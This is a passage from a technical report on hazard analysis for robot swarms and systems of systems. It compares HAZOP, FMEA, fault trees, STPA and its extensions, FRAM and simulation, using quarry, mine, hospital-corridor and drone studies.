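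Analysts therefore prune the table, most simply by deleting combinations that cannot occur. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, automated this for a driverless truck that follows a works vehicle along the hard shoulder to protect road workers. Their database combined 37 malfunctions with road scenes to produce 5,328 events for each of four operating modes. Filters reduced these to between 344 and 377 per mode, of which experts judged between 105 and 238 hazardous.

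Some of the filters are safe. For example, the truck never exceeds 10 km/h in its automated modes, so events at 80 km/h do not matter. But another filter, which follows ISO 26262, removes any event that combines two or more malfunctions or exceeded operating limits, so the experts never considered a perception error on a road narrower than the truck was designed for. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that the number of relevant events would rise significantly if they allowed two malfunctions at once.

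Analysts can also group identical machines. If the ten machines are seven haulers, two loaders and a server, there are only eight kinds of ordered pair, and the table shrinks from 4,050 cells to 360. The smaller table omits effects that depend on how many machines interact. One row can describe two haulers that meet at a crossing, but seven haulers at the same crossing may behave quite differently. Deleting pairs of machines that exchange no messages also shrinks the table, but analysts then miss machines that affect each other through a shared road.

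Pumfrey recommends working backward from a system's outputs. If no deviation in an output can cause harm, the analyst can skip everything that feeds only that output. This is sound for a single computer and saves a great deal of work. But in a group, an output that is harmless from one machine can be dangerous when several machines produce it together.

Osborne and colleagues give the best evidence for pruning. They first identified decisions with hazardous outcomes, then applied guide words only to the points in the diagram that could lead to them. This produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. For comparison, they then carried out a full HAZOP-UML analysis, which ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots.

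However, their method drops outcomes that are "safe but inefficient", such as a robot correctly detecting a blind corner and an object, then stopping and waiting. Dropping these outcomes is reasonable for a single robot, but in the hospital corridor, stopping and waiting blocked the fire door. The method would therefore have dropped the cause of the jam before anyone considered the group. Osborne and colleagues plan to extend the method to several robots, and would then need to reconsider which outcomes count as safe.

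### Whether the quarry hazards are emergent

Ul Muram and colleagues present their study as an analysis of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that comes from the machines' individual actions and interactions. They argue that a failure in one machine can spread to others and cause an accident there. If a wheel loader's position arrives late, a hauler that is working properly may drive too close to the loader, and an analyst who examined only the hauler might not see why. They add that an earlier study of the quarry, which used STPA to look for unsafe commands, did not investigate the causes of communication failures.

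Ul Muram and colleagues are right that the hazard depends on more than one machine. In row H06, the hauler that receives the wrong mission may carry it out perfectly. But a hazard that involves several machines is not necessarily emergent, in the sense of arising from behaviour that nobody specified in any part. Of the 18 rows they print, six describe a message that is late, missing, repeated, incomplete, wrong or misdirected. The other twelve describe a GPS unit, laser scanner, camera or speed sensor that fails or gives poor information, sometimes only because the light is bad or an object is too far away.

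One way to test whether a row describes an emergent hazard is to suppose that everything in its "cause" column has been fixed and see whether the hazard remains. If the position reports arrive on time, the hauler in H01 keeps its distance and the hazard is gone. In the hospital corridor, the robots' sensors, messages and brakes all work and the door is still blocked, so there is nothing to fix. By this test, the quarry rows describe faults in interactions or in sensing rather than emergent hazards. Ul Muram and colleagues at one point equate communication failures with "emergent interactions", a definition that would exclude the Millennium Bridge.

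Analysts can still use guide words to find hazards in which no component has failed. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied SHARD and STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They first worked with clinicians and patient representatives to map the whole procedure, including what the patient and radiographer do. An analyst needs this map to judge whether the robot has moved too EARLY. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed actions or from misreading the system's state. However, these hazards are still deviations from an agreed sequence.

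The quarry could also jam in the same way as the hospital corridor. Haulers wait for the crusher, the crusher waits for haulers, and the excavator stops when either takes too long. A small delay could bunch the haulers together even if every message arrived on time. To look for such jams, a team has to apply guide words to the whole fleet.

### Guide words for the group

AERoS, by Abeywickrama and colleagues, is a precedent for setting requirements for a swarm as a whole, but it does not use guide words to derive them. The following guide words are an illustration, not an established list.

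| Guide word and parameter | Deviation from the group's intent | How it could happen without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| MORE clustering | Too many machines are in one place | Every robot takes the shortest route, and the routes share a corridor |
| LESS spread | Part of the area has no machine in it | Every search drone flies towards the strongest signal |
| SAME action at once | Machines that should act at different times act together | Every hauler leaves to charge at the same battery level |
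| NO progress | The whole group stands still | Each machine gives way to another |

MORE, LESS and NO are ordinary guide words applied to new parameters. SAME is a new guide word. It is unnecessary in a HAZOP of a single valve but useful here, because identical machines that follow identical rules are likely to do the same thing at the same time.

As an example of the third row, suppose a quarry has ten haulers and two charging places. The waiting lane is 60 metres long and each hauler takes up 15 metres, so four can wait there. The team writes the group's intent as "the queue for charging never reaches the haul road". All ten haulers start the shift fully charged, drive the same route and leave to charge when their batteries fall to 30%, so they arrive within a few minutes of each other. Two start charging, four fill the lane and the other four wait on the haul road.

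| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | SAME |
| Parameter | Time at which haulers leave to charge |
| Deviation | All ten leave within a few minutes |
| Possible causes | Equal charge at the start of the shift; equal routes; the same 30% threshold |
| Consequences | Four haulers block the haul road, and rescue vehicles cannot pass |
| Safeguards | Obstacle detection prevents collisions, but does not clear the road |
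| Actions required | Give haulers different thresholds; let a hauler leave only when it has a reserved place |

None of the listed causes involves a malfunction. To identify them, the team had to ask what all the machines have in common, rather than what might fail in one of them.

The team should also check the actions. If a charge takes 30 minutes, two charging places serve ten haulers in five rounds, and the last pair waits two hours. A hauler that keeps working until it gets a reservation could still run out of power on the ramp and block the road. The team should set the thresholds so that the last hauler has enough charge for the wait, or add charging places.

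Simple arithmetic is enough for this row because the haulers' timing is predictable. MORE clustering in a hospital corridor is harder to analyse. A team can agree that robots might jam there, but it cannot determine by discussion alone whether a jam would take eight robots or eighty.

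## Following single faults as they spread through a group

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a single robot, the analyst lists the ways its parts can fail and what the robot then does wrong. For a group, the analyst keeps this list and asks what each failure does to the other robots. In the robot cloakroom, for example, one robot with a failed motor could block a passage for the whole swarm. The analyst should also note which of the robot's functions still work after the failure, because the other robots will keep responding to them.

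### Six faults in a swarm

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) carried out an FMEA of a robot swarm that moves to a target, such as an oil spill, and surrounds it. To stay together, each robot broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours by radio, and turns back when lost connections suggest that it is leaving the swarm. Robots that sense the target turn back more readily than the rest, and this difference moves the whole swarm towards the target.

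They listed six faults and judged how each one, if a small number of robots had it, would affect five swarm behaviours, such as staying together and avoiding obstacles. Based on simulations, they conservatively took "a small number" to mean under 5% of the swarm.

| What fails in the robot | Effect on the swarm | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | The robot cannot move but stays in the radio network, and holds the others back | Serious whenever the swarm has to move |
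| Communications | The robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target | Minor |
| Target sensor | The swarm slows down slightly at most | None |
| Control system | The robot drives away or, at worst, stands still and holds the others back | Minor to serious |
| Everything, as in a power failure | The robot becomes a stationary obstacle | None |

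Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six were serious. In all six, a robot that could not move but was still in contact "anchored" the swarm. A complete breakdown was the least serious fault for the swarm, although it was the worst for the robot itself.

This analysis was qualitative, and some entries are guesses. For example, Winfield and Nembrini thought a robot with a control failure would probably drive straight ahead, and included the possibility that it would stand still only as a precaution. In some of their simulations the swarm pulled free of its anchor, which they said needed further study.

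### Experiments with an anchored swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small laboratory robots that sense each other by infrared instead of radio. Each robot turns away from anything too close. If it has not done so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from its neighbours' infrared flashes. Robots with a clear view of a beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours, which moves the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This method needs at least five robots.

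They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them, running each case ten times. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to leave a robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 | 174 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 | 172 |
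| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

The extra minute for one dead robot could easily be chance, but the further eight minutes for a robot with only its motors dead are too many to be chance. A dead robot stops flashing, so the others steer around it, but a robot that has lost only its motors keeps flashing, and its neighbours keep turning back towards it. Even when the swarm with two such robots did reach the beacon, it left up to three healthy robots behind with them.

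Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes the standard form, which has the unwanted event at the top, random basic events at the bottom, and AND and OR gates connecting them. For the e-pucks, the top event could be "the swarm does not reach the beacon", with an OR gate below it. One branch is the loss of six or more robots, which leaves too few to move as a swarm. The other is anchoring, an AND gate that requires a robot's motors to have failed and its infrared signals to still work. Working signals are not a failure, so an analyst who enters only failures in the tree will miss the combination.

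Standard fault trees also do not represent timing, which matters here because a second robot may fail before the swarm has moved clear of the first. Dynamic fault trees have gates that respond to the order of events, or to events that happen at the same time.

### How many robots can fail

Suppose a task needs at least *k* working robots out of *N*, and each robot survives the mission with probability *r*. The probability of success is then

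*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *r*ⁱ × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *N*.

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* survivors from *N* robots. With ten robots, seven needed and each 95% likely to survive, the sum has four terms:

| Survivors | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95¹⁰ | 59.9% |
| 9 | 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 | 31.5% |
| 8 | 45 × 0.95⁸ × 0.05² | 7.5% |
| 7 | 120 × 0.95⁷ × 0.05³ | 1.0% |
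| At least 7 | Sum | 99.9% |

Now suppose that every failure is partial and that a single one anchors the group. The mission then succeeds only if all ten robots survive, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The three spare robots no longer help, and adding more lowers the probability of success, to 36% with 20 robots. If half of the failures are partial and the rest are complete breakdowns, ten robots succeed about 78% of the time.

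The robots in this example still fail independently, and the figure of 0.95¹⁰ depends on that independence. The false assumption is that a failed robot has no effect on whether the others can do their work.

An even simpler formula, 1 − *p*ᴺ, where *p* is the probability that one robot fails, treats the swarm as working until the last robot fails. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, reject it because a single robot cannot produce swarm behaviour. They prefer to distinguish between complete failure, with probability *p*₆, and motor failure, with probability *p*₁:

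*R* = (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ

With *p*₆ = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.001, reliability is highest with three or four robots. That is too few for the intended behaviour, so any useful swarm is larger than the most reliable size. The formula assumes that one working robot is enough, and the paper recommends combining it with a minimum number *k* of working robots.

Bjerknes and Winfield estimated how anchoring limits the size of their swarm. The swarm's speed is proportional to 1/√*N* and its diameter to √*N*. On average, it has to travel half its diameter to get clear of a failed robot, so the time needed is proportional to *N*. The measured time of 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot. They also assumed that the swarm can free itself only if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails.

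On these assumptions, 40 robots need almost an hour to get clear of one anchored robot. Each robot has about an 11% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of failures is between four and five. The swarm can tolerate only four, so its reliability is about 0.5. If robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from 20 robots to 70. The exact figures are uncertain because the 10% limit and the 87.9 seconds both come from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every failure as a motor failure.

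### Testing for harmful robots

A test that removes robots from a swarm cannot reveal anchoring. In the fault tests of *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), failed robots no longer move or take part in the task, so the results apply only to complete breakdowns. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) uses a better design, comparing 25 robots, one of them faulty, with 24 healthy ones. The difference in performance between the two swarms is the harm the faulty robot does beyond the loss of its own work. The simulated swarm tolerated up to three robots that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver its items.

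Other robots may struggle to detect a partial failure because the faulty robot still sends normal signals. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2023) proposes that robots detect developing faults early and go for maintenance while they can still move. This prevented failures in the cases tested. The approach suits faults that develop gradually, which *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) argues are common, but a motor that fails without warning would still hold the swarm in place.

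### Faults that pass between different systems

In a system of systems, a fault in one machine often reaches another as wrong information. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, gives the example of two US Army helicopters that American fighter jets shot down over Iraq. A surveillance aircraft had identified the helicopters as friendly, but the fighters received them as unidentified. Redmond distinguishes five kinds of hazard between systems:

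| Hazard | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A failure in one system passes to another over a defined link | A radar reports a friendly aircraft as a threat |
| Proximity | One system affects another without a defined link | Radio energy corrupts the signals of a nearby system |
| Resource | Systems need more of something than there is, or the same part of it | Too many drones share the radio bandwidth, and one loses contact |
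| Reconfiguration | Information gets lost when the group changes | A new command centre launches a missile that is still in maintenance mode |
| Interoperability | The receiver interprets a message differently from the sender | One system measures bearings from true north and another from magnetic north |

Redmond's technique covers only interface hazards. The analyst lists the systems and their possible connections, then uses guide words to describe, for each system, the accidents it could cause, the wrong inputs that would lead to them, and the wrong outputs it could send. Software then searches backward from each accident for a chain of inputs and outputs that traces it to a failure in another system. In one such chain, an airborne laser misidentifies a target, the command centre passes the error on, and a destroyer's missile hits a friendly system.

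Redmond tried this on the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, using simplified data inferred from each component's role. With 11 systems, the software found 364 interface hazards. Redmond then added an imaginary launch detector that could make one kind of error, a false alarm, and the software found 18 more hazards. The other systems' descriptions did not have to change, which is useful for a group whose members change. The count of 364 is less informative because many of the hazards were nearly identical. The most important one, mistaking a friendly system for a threat, was already known from the Patriot missile system.

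The method becomes unwieldy when an accident requires several wrong inputs at once. Ten inputs and ten guide words give 100 single deviations. Redmond counts 9,000 combinations for two inputs and 720,000 for three, but these figures include the same combination in every possible order. Without the repeats there are 4,500 and 120,000, still too many for a team to discuss.

### Trials in a quarry and a mine

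The Hazard Ontology is a fixed vocabulary for describing hazards, with 11 concepts and 14 relationships. In *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, Adach, Ali and colleagues applied it to an automated quarry. In one scenario, an operator cannot update a wheel loader. The loader malfunctions (the "initiating condition" in the ontology) and sends outdated data (the "initiating event"). A dump truck then collides with the loader.

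Adach and colleagues classify the collision as the hazard and the damage to the loader as the mishap. Under this report's definitions, the collision is already an accident, and the hazard is a truck driving on outdated information. They report that the ontology helped them identify hazards they might otherwise have missed, but they did not compare it with another method. One of their examples, a truck that fails to detect a person in bad weather, would also turn up in an ordinary analysis of the truck. They found that the method produces a vast amount of data. Adach's *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* adds deliberate attacks and has 17 concepts and 49 relationships, so it is likely to produce even more data.

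The Composite Hazard Analysis Technique uses the analyses engineers have already made of each system. It accepts FMEAs, fault trees and event trees, which work forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. A tool connects their entries with three kinds of link: influence links show that a fault in one system affects another, overlap links show that two faults have the same consequence, and countermeasure links show that a safeguard in one system can help against a fault elsewhere. Engineers can use the resulting graph to follow a fault forward or trace an accident back.

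*SafeSoCPS* (Ali, Hussain and Hong, 2022) reports that this approach found 63% more faults in interactions and 18% more faults overall in a case study with rescue robots. In *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation*, Ali and Punnekkat then applied it to an underground mine where driverless machines and human drivers share a tunnel. In one chain in their graph, outdated software in the traffic management system fails, the driverless machines lose contact with traffic management, and a collision may follow.

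The graph also lists an emergency stop as a countermeasure to collisions, but Ali and Punnekkat point out that the stop command cannot reach driverless machines that have lost contact, so it would not help in this chain. An engineer therefore has to check each countermeasure against every route to the accident. The graph can have hundreds of nodes, although the tool can display one fault's connections separately. It also depends on the original analyses, so a fault missing from all of them will not appear.

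### When there is no fault to follow

All of these techniques depend on there being a fault. An FMEA begins with a list of failures, and Redmond's search ends when it reaches a failure. In the earlier example of the haulers queuing to charge, there is no failure to list. In Redmond's table, resource and interoperability hazards can occur while every system works as designed, and Redmond expected them to need their own techniques. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that losses from interactions between correctly working components are becoming more common and more important.

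Winfield and colleagues make a related distinction between random faults, which FMEA can handle, and design errors. For a swarm as a whole, they describe design errors as flaws in the specification of its behaviour, which may be contradictory or omit an environmental condition. Such errors can matter even when no robot has failed.

An analyst could start an FMEA from a normal event instead of a failure, but a list of parts and their failures does not help in choosing the event.

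## Finding unsafe commands and failed coordination

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands, whereas an FMEA starts from failures. The analyst asks in which situations each command would be dangerous, even if every part of the system works. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the method. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, divides it into four steps. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) divides the same work into two steps, finding the unsafe commands and then finding their causes.

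### Two robots and a doorway

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, use a hospital corridor with a doorway wide enough for only one of them. A dispatcher program on a server sends each robot a "go" signal. A robot may move through the doorway only while its signal is on, and it reports "clear" when it has come out. Each robot also stops by itself when something is less than a metre ahead.

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people concerned refuse to accept, so the term covers accidents but also, for example, a failed mission. Here the losses are an injured person (L1) and a damaged robot (L2). There are two hazards:

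- H1: both robots are in the doorway at once, which can lead to L2.
- H2: robots block the doorway for more than ten seconds, which can lead to L1 if people have to escape from a fire.

Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe the whole system, so "robot A's sensor fails" would not qualify. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that at most one robot may be in the doorway.

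The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The dispatcher is at the top, the robots' onboard controllers are below it, and the wheels are at the bottom. Commands go down and feedback, such as the "clear" reports, goes up. Each controller has a process model, its internal record of what it controls. The dispatcher's process model records only whether the doorway is empty. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that the receiver will obey it.

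In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| What is unsafe | Example with the go signal to robot B | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | B restarts in the doorway and gets no signal, so it cannot leave | H2 |
| Giving the command | B gets the signal while A is in the doorway | H1 |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | B restarts in the doorway and gets the signal after 30 seconds | H2 |
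| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The signal ends when B is halfway through | H2 |

The last row applies only to commands with a duration. An analyst's table can be incomplete even though Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", because every entry also needs a context, such as "while A is in the doorway", and somebody has to think of it. The context must be the true situation, even if the dispatcher's records show something else. STPA assumes the worst case, so an entry stays in the table even if a safeguard, such as B's own sensor, would probably stop B before it hit A.

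The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur. Suppose A was designed to report "clear" when its rear bumper leaves the doorway, but the hospital has since attached a trailer to it. The dispatcher then records the doorway as empty while the trailer is still inside, and sends B its signal. The bumper sensor, the message and the dispatcher have all worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar failure in the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

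The analyst also looks for correct commands that have the wrong result. For example, the dispatcher may end B's signal in time, but B slides into the doorway on a wet floor. Leveson and Thomas warn against just listing single causes such as "lost message", because that turns the step into an FMEA and misses causes that act together.

### Why STPA might suit emergent behaviour

Leveson and Thomas regard safety as an emergent property. Whether two aircraft are a safe distance apart depends on both, so nobody can tell by inspecting only one. Analysing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can examine interactions in pairs. The Millennium Bridge did not meet at least the first two conditions.

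Their remedy is to constrain how the parts interact and make a controller responsible for enforcing those constraints. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control prevents this by coordinating all the flights, even though each aircraft may not get its best route.

One of their examples is much like the hospital robots that blocked a fire door. In Washington state, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the device worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars off at port, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

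STPA can also reveal that nobody is responsible for a constraint. The thirty hospital robots had no dispatcher, so an analyst who started from the group's fire-door rule and drew the control structure would find no controller responsible for enforcing it. This is useful to know even before anyone has worked out how a jam could form. The hospital could add a dispatcher, or it could keep the swarm decentralised by giving every robot a rule against stopping near fire doors.

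The accidents in the handbook illustrate the argument, but they are weak evidence that STPA predicts such events, because Leveson and Thomas already knew what had happened. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) also cites significantly lower accident rates in aviation and other industries that use a systems approach. But aviation has strong central control, so we can learn little about swarms from its record.

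### The objection from the quarry

Baumgart and Punnekkat reach a different conclusion in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, where they apply STPA to the automated quarry. They find the method useful for communication problems, but "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems" and unable to deal with emergent behaviour in a system of systems.

Researchers studied the handover of a hauler from the fleet control server to a person with a remote control. In a first brainstorming session on a simplified version, they identified 15 unsafe control actions. In one, the server commands a hauler to switch to remote control when nobody has requested it, and the hauler may keep moving with no one in control.

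Baumgart and Punnekkat mainly object that an analyst who examines one command at a time can miss hazards that arise only from a combination of commands, a chain of failures or a change of state, and that the control structure does not show what state each machine is in. An analyst therefore cannot tell from it that the server and the hauler disagree about who is in control.

The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), which Punnekkat led, compared the quarry results with Redmond's five kinds of hazard between systems:

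| Hazard | Can STPA find it? |
|---|---|
| Interface | Yes |
| Interoperability | Yes, with an extra guide word for messages that the receiver misinterprets |
| Reconfiguration | Only to a limited extent |
| Resource | Not directly |
| Proximity | Not directly |

Whenever the quarry's routes or machines change, the team would have to revisit the whole diagram and analyse the commands again. The last two rows arise because the diagram shows commands and feedback, but not how much radio bandwidth the machines share or how close together they are. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually capture physical proximity.

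Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat added Petri nets to deal with changes of state, in a paper that the SUCCESS Project Team reprints. A Petri net is a diagram in which markers move from one state to another when certain events occur. The researchers drew one net for each system, joined the nets and simulated the handover. In some runs, the hauler had markers in both automatic and remote mode. A real hauler cannot be in both, but the result led them to a plausible error. An operator could hand the hauler back by mistake and immediately ask for it again while the server's command to return to automatic mode is still on its way. The hauler would then receive conflicting instructions and might end up in the wrong state.

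This is a good find, but it is weaker evidence against STPA than it seems, because a more thorough STPA might have found the same error. The operator's second request comes too early, and "too early" is one of STPA's own prompts. For this command, Baumgart and Punnekkat's table includes only a request that comes too late, which they judged frustrating for the operator but harmless. The handbook also lets analysts include machine states and previous commands in the context, and lists delayed messages and conflicting commands among the causes to consider. The Petri nets also have limits, since the model was already complex with only one hauler, and joining the nets required manual adjustments that could introduce mistakes.

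The objection does hold in the doorway example. Suppose A gets its signal while the doorway is empty, but B is waiting just beyond it. A drives in, detects B and stops. B is not allowed to enter while A is inside, and neither robot can reverse, so the doorway is blocked even though both robots have followed their rules. STPA can find this jam because an analyst who examines A's own "stop" command will see that stopping in the doorway for more than ten seconds leads to H2, and can then ask what might make A stop there.

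A hazard is harder to find when it requires several machines to be in particular states at once. If each robot can be away, waiting, in the doorway or just past it, two robots have 16 possible combinations of positions, and ten have more than a million (4¹⁰). Basic STPA lets the analyst use any of these combinations as a context, but has no procedure for choosing which ones to examine. It also cannot show how many robots it takes to cause a jam.

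### Searching for unsafe combinations

In an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, Kopeikin (2024) developed STPA-Teaming, a version of STPA for finding unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. It builds on *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), which provides a framework for describing how controllers work together. The analyst looks for four problems with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. At the doorway, a gap would mean that neither the dispatcher nor B's controller is responsible for moving B out of A's way. An overlap would mean that two dispatchers can both send go signals.

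An algorithm groups the combinations at a more abstract level to keep their number manageable before the analyst goes into detail. Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. A second analysis with any method might find something new, so this result does not show how much the extension contributed. But it counters the complaint that STPA can examine only one command at a time.

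### Drone operators in Norway

Kip Johnson introduced another extension, STPA-Coordination, in a 2017 MIT thesis. It adds nine elements that people and machines need for coordination, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. For each element, the analyst asks how a problem with it could lead to an unsafe command. These elements are different from the nine "dynamics" of collaboration in Kopeikin's thesis.

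In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a course for drone operators at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The five-day course had a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flying. The operators controlled up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the results, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

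The data came from voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes, instructors' debriefings and structured reviews after the exercises. The results focus on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted the first, and the operators completed the second in poor visibility under low cloud.

| Element | Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or came from an equal, especially when they changed roles | Show on the screen who has authority to give commands |
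| Communication and feedback | Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed operators, who then missed information or reacted late | Filter alerts and put the important ones first |
| Predictability and common understanding | Operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task | Show the status of each task and make the drones' decisions easier to understand |

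All of these problems could occur without a faulty drone. The drones' automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost contact or its battery ran low. Coordination problems tended to involve several elements at once. For instance, an operator who is unsure who is in command may also misjudge what a drone will do next.

Stensrud and colleagues do not give the number of operators, and they had no comparison group. They state that the analysis was more complete than an informal review could have been, but they did not carry out such a review. They also credit the resulting changes with improving coordination, but report no measurements from before and after. They did the analysis because observers had already noticed lost radio contact, drained batteries and drones that did not do what operators intended. The study therefore shows that STPA-Coordination can be used to organise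 known problems and turn them into design changes, but not whether it can predict new problems or find emergent behaviour among the drones themselves.

### Controllers that adapt or learn

A self-adaptive system changes its own settings or structure while it operates. It has a managed part that does the work and a managing part that adjusts the managed part. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) says that most earlier hazard analyses of such systems covered only the managed part and assumed that the adjustments would go as planned.

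They added a standard control structure for the managing part, with components that monitor, analyse, plan and carry out changes, and a shared store of information. The analyst also assigns each adaptation to one of four types, which determine what to check:

| Type | Effect on safety | What to check, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Whether monitoring slows down a critical task |
| I | The system chooses from options that are always safe | Whether it could choose an option that is not on the list |
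| II | The system chooses from options that are safe under certain conditions | Whether its information about the conditions could be out of date |
| III | Nobody can show in advance that the options are safe | Whether the system could switch to a safe fallback too late |

Diemert and Weber tried this on three systems and identified 8 unsafe control actions for a water heater they had devised, 29 for a wireless sensor network and 45 for an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The managing software uses an inaccurate model of how speed affects the sensor and makes the vehicle go faster, so the sensor's measurements become unreliable.

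These trials show that the method is workable, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA, because Diemert and Weber did not compare the two. They also did not test whether different analysts would get similar results. For the sensor network, they modelled one typical node and the nodes that report to it instead of the whole network. This keeps the diagram readable, but makes it easy to miss an effect that appears only when many nodes adapt at once.

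Some controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The resulting neural network turns sensor readings directly into actions, so it has no separate "avoid the obstacle" command for an analyst to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and treats the desired behaviour in each phase as a command. It then tests each phase under disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, and uses the failures to improve the training.

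The test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest and land. In the obstacle phase, a tree stood between the drone and its target, and the wind was stronger.

| Wind speed (metres a second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, 90% of flights succeeded. The drone was supposed to stay at least 25 centimetres from obstacles, and coming closer is the first hazard that Senczyszyn and colleagues list. Yet it came closer even in still air, on flights that they counted as successful. This contradicts their conclusion that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second around obstacles like those in its training.

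They then added wind to the training, along with a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether this helped. They also tested only one drone. Drones with the same learned controller might all respond to a gust in the same way and converge on the same gap between the trees, which a test of one drone would not reveal.

### Normal variations that add up

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from the functions that people and machines perform, rather than from an unsafe command or a failure. The analyst lists these functions and how each depends on the others. For instance, one function may need another's output as an input, or may have to wait for another to finish. The analyst then considers how much each function normally varies and looks for variations that could reinforce one another.

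At the hospital doorway, a robot might take eight seconds to pass through with a heavy load, pause for two seconds to let a nurse go by, and lose another second because the dispatcher is busy. Each delay is normal, but together they block the doorway for 11 seconds, one second over the limit. An STPA table could include "the robot stays in the doorway too long", but an analyst using FRAM would look for the small delays that cause it.

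Adriaensen (2022) tried FRAM on a robot that works alongside people, together with the accident model behind STPA and a third method, for analysing teamwork. Adriaensen found that each added something useful to conventional risk analysis. Leveson, who disagrees with Hollnagel's broader approach to safety, puts the word "model" in quotation marks when referring to FRAM in *Safety III* (2020). A FRAM diagram can show that the three delays at the doorway might coincide, but the hospital would need measurements or a simulation to find out how often they will.

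## Using simulation to expose behaviour nobody listed

Whether delivery robots jam in a corridor depends on too many small events to track in a table, so a team has to simulate the robots as a group.

In *Agent-based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport*, Stroeve and Everdij (2017) recommend starting with a workshop of experienced operators. If the interactions are too complicated for the workshop, analysts describe each agent (a person or machine that acts) and reason through what would happen, which Stroeve and Everdij call "mental simulation". This often exposes weak spots in the description and is sometimes enough. Otherwise the analysts add numbers, write the model as a program and run it, which lets them try far more combinations than they could in their heads.

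### What the model needs

A model for hazard analysis has four parts. For the hospital corridor, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents with decision rules | Thirty robots that stop when something is within a metre; nurses who walk, wait or push a robot aside |
| Environment | The corridor's width, the fire door, the lift |
| Injected deviations | A late message, a dead motor, a trolley left in the way |
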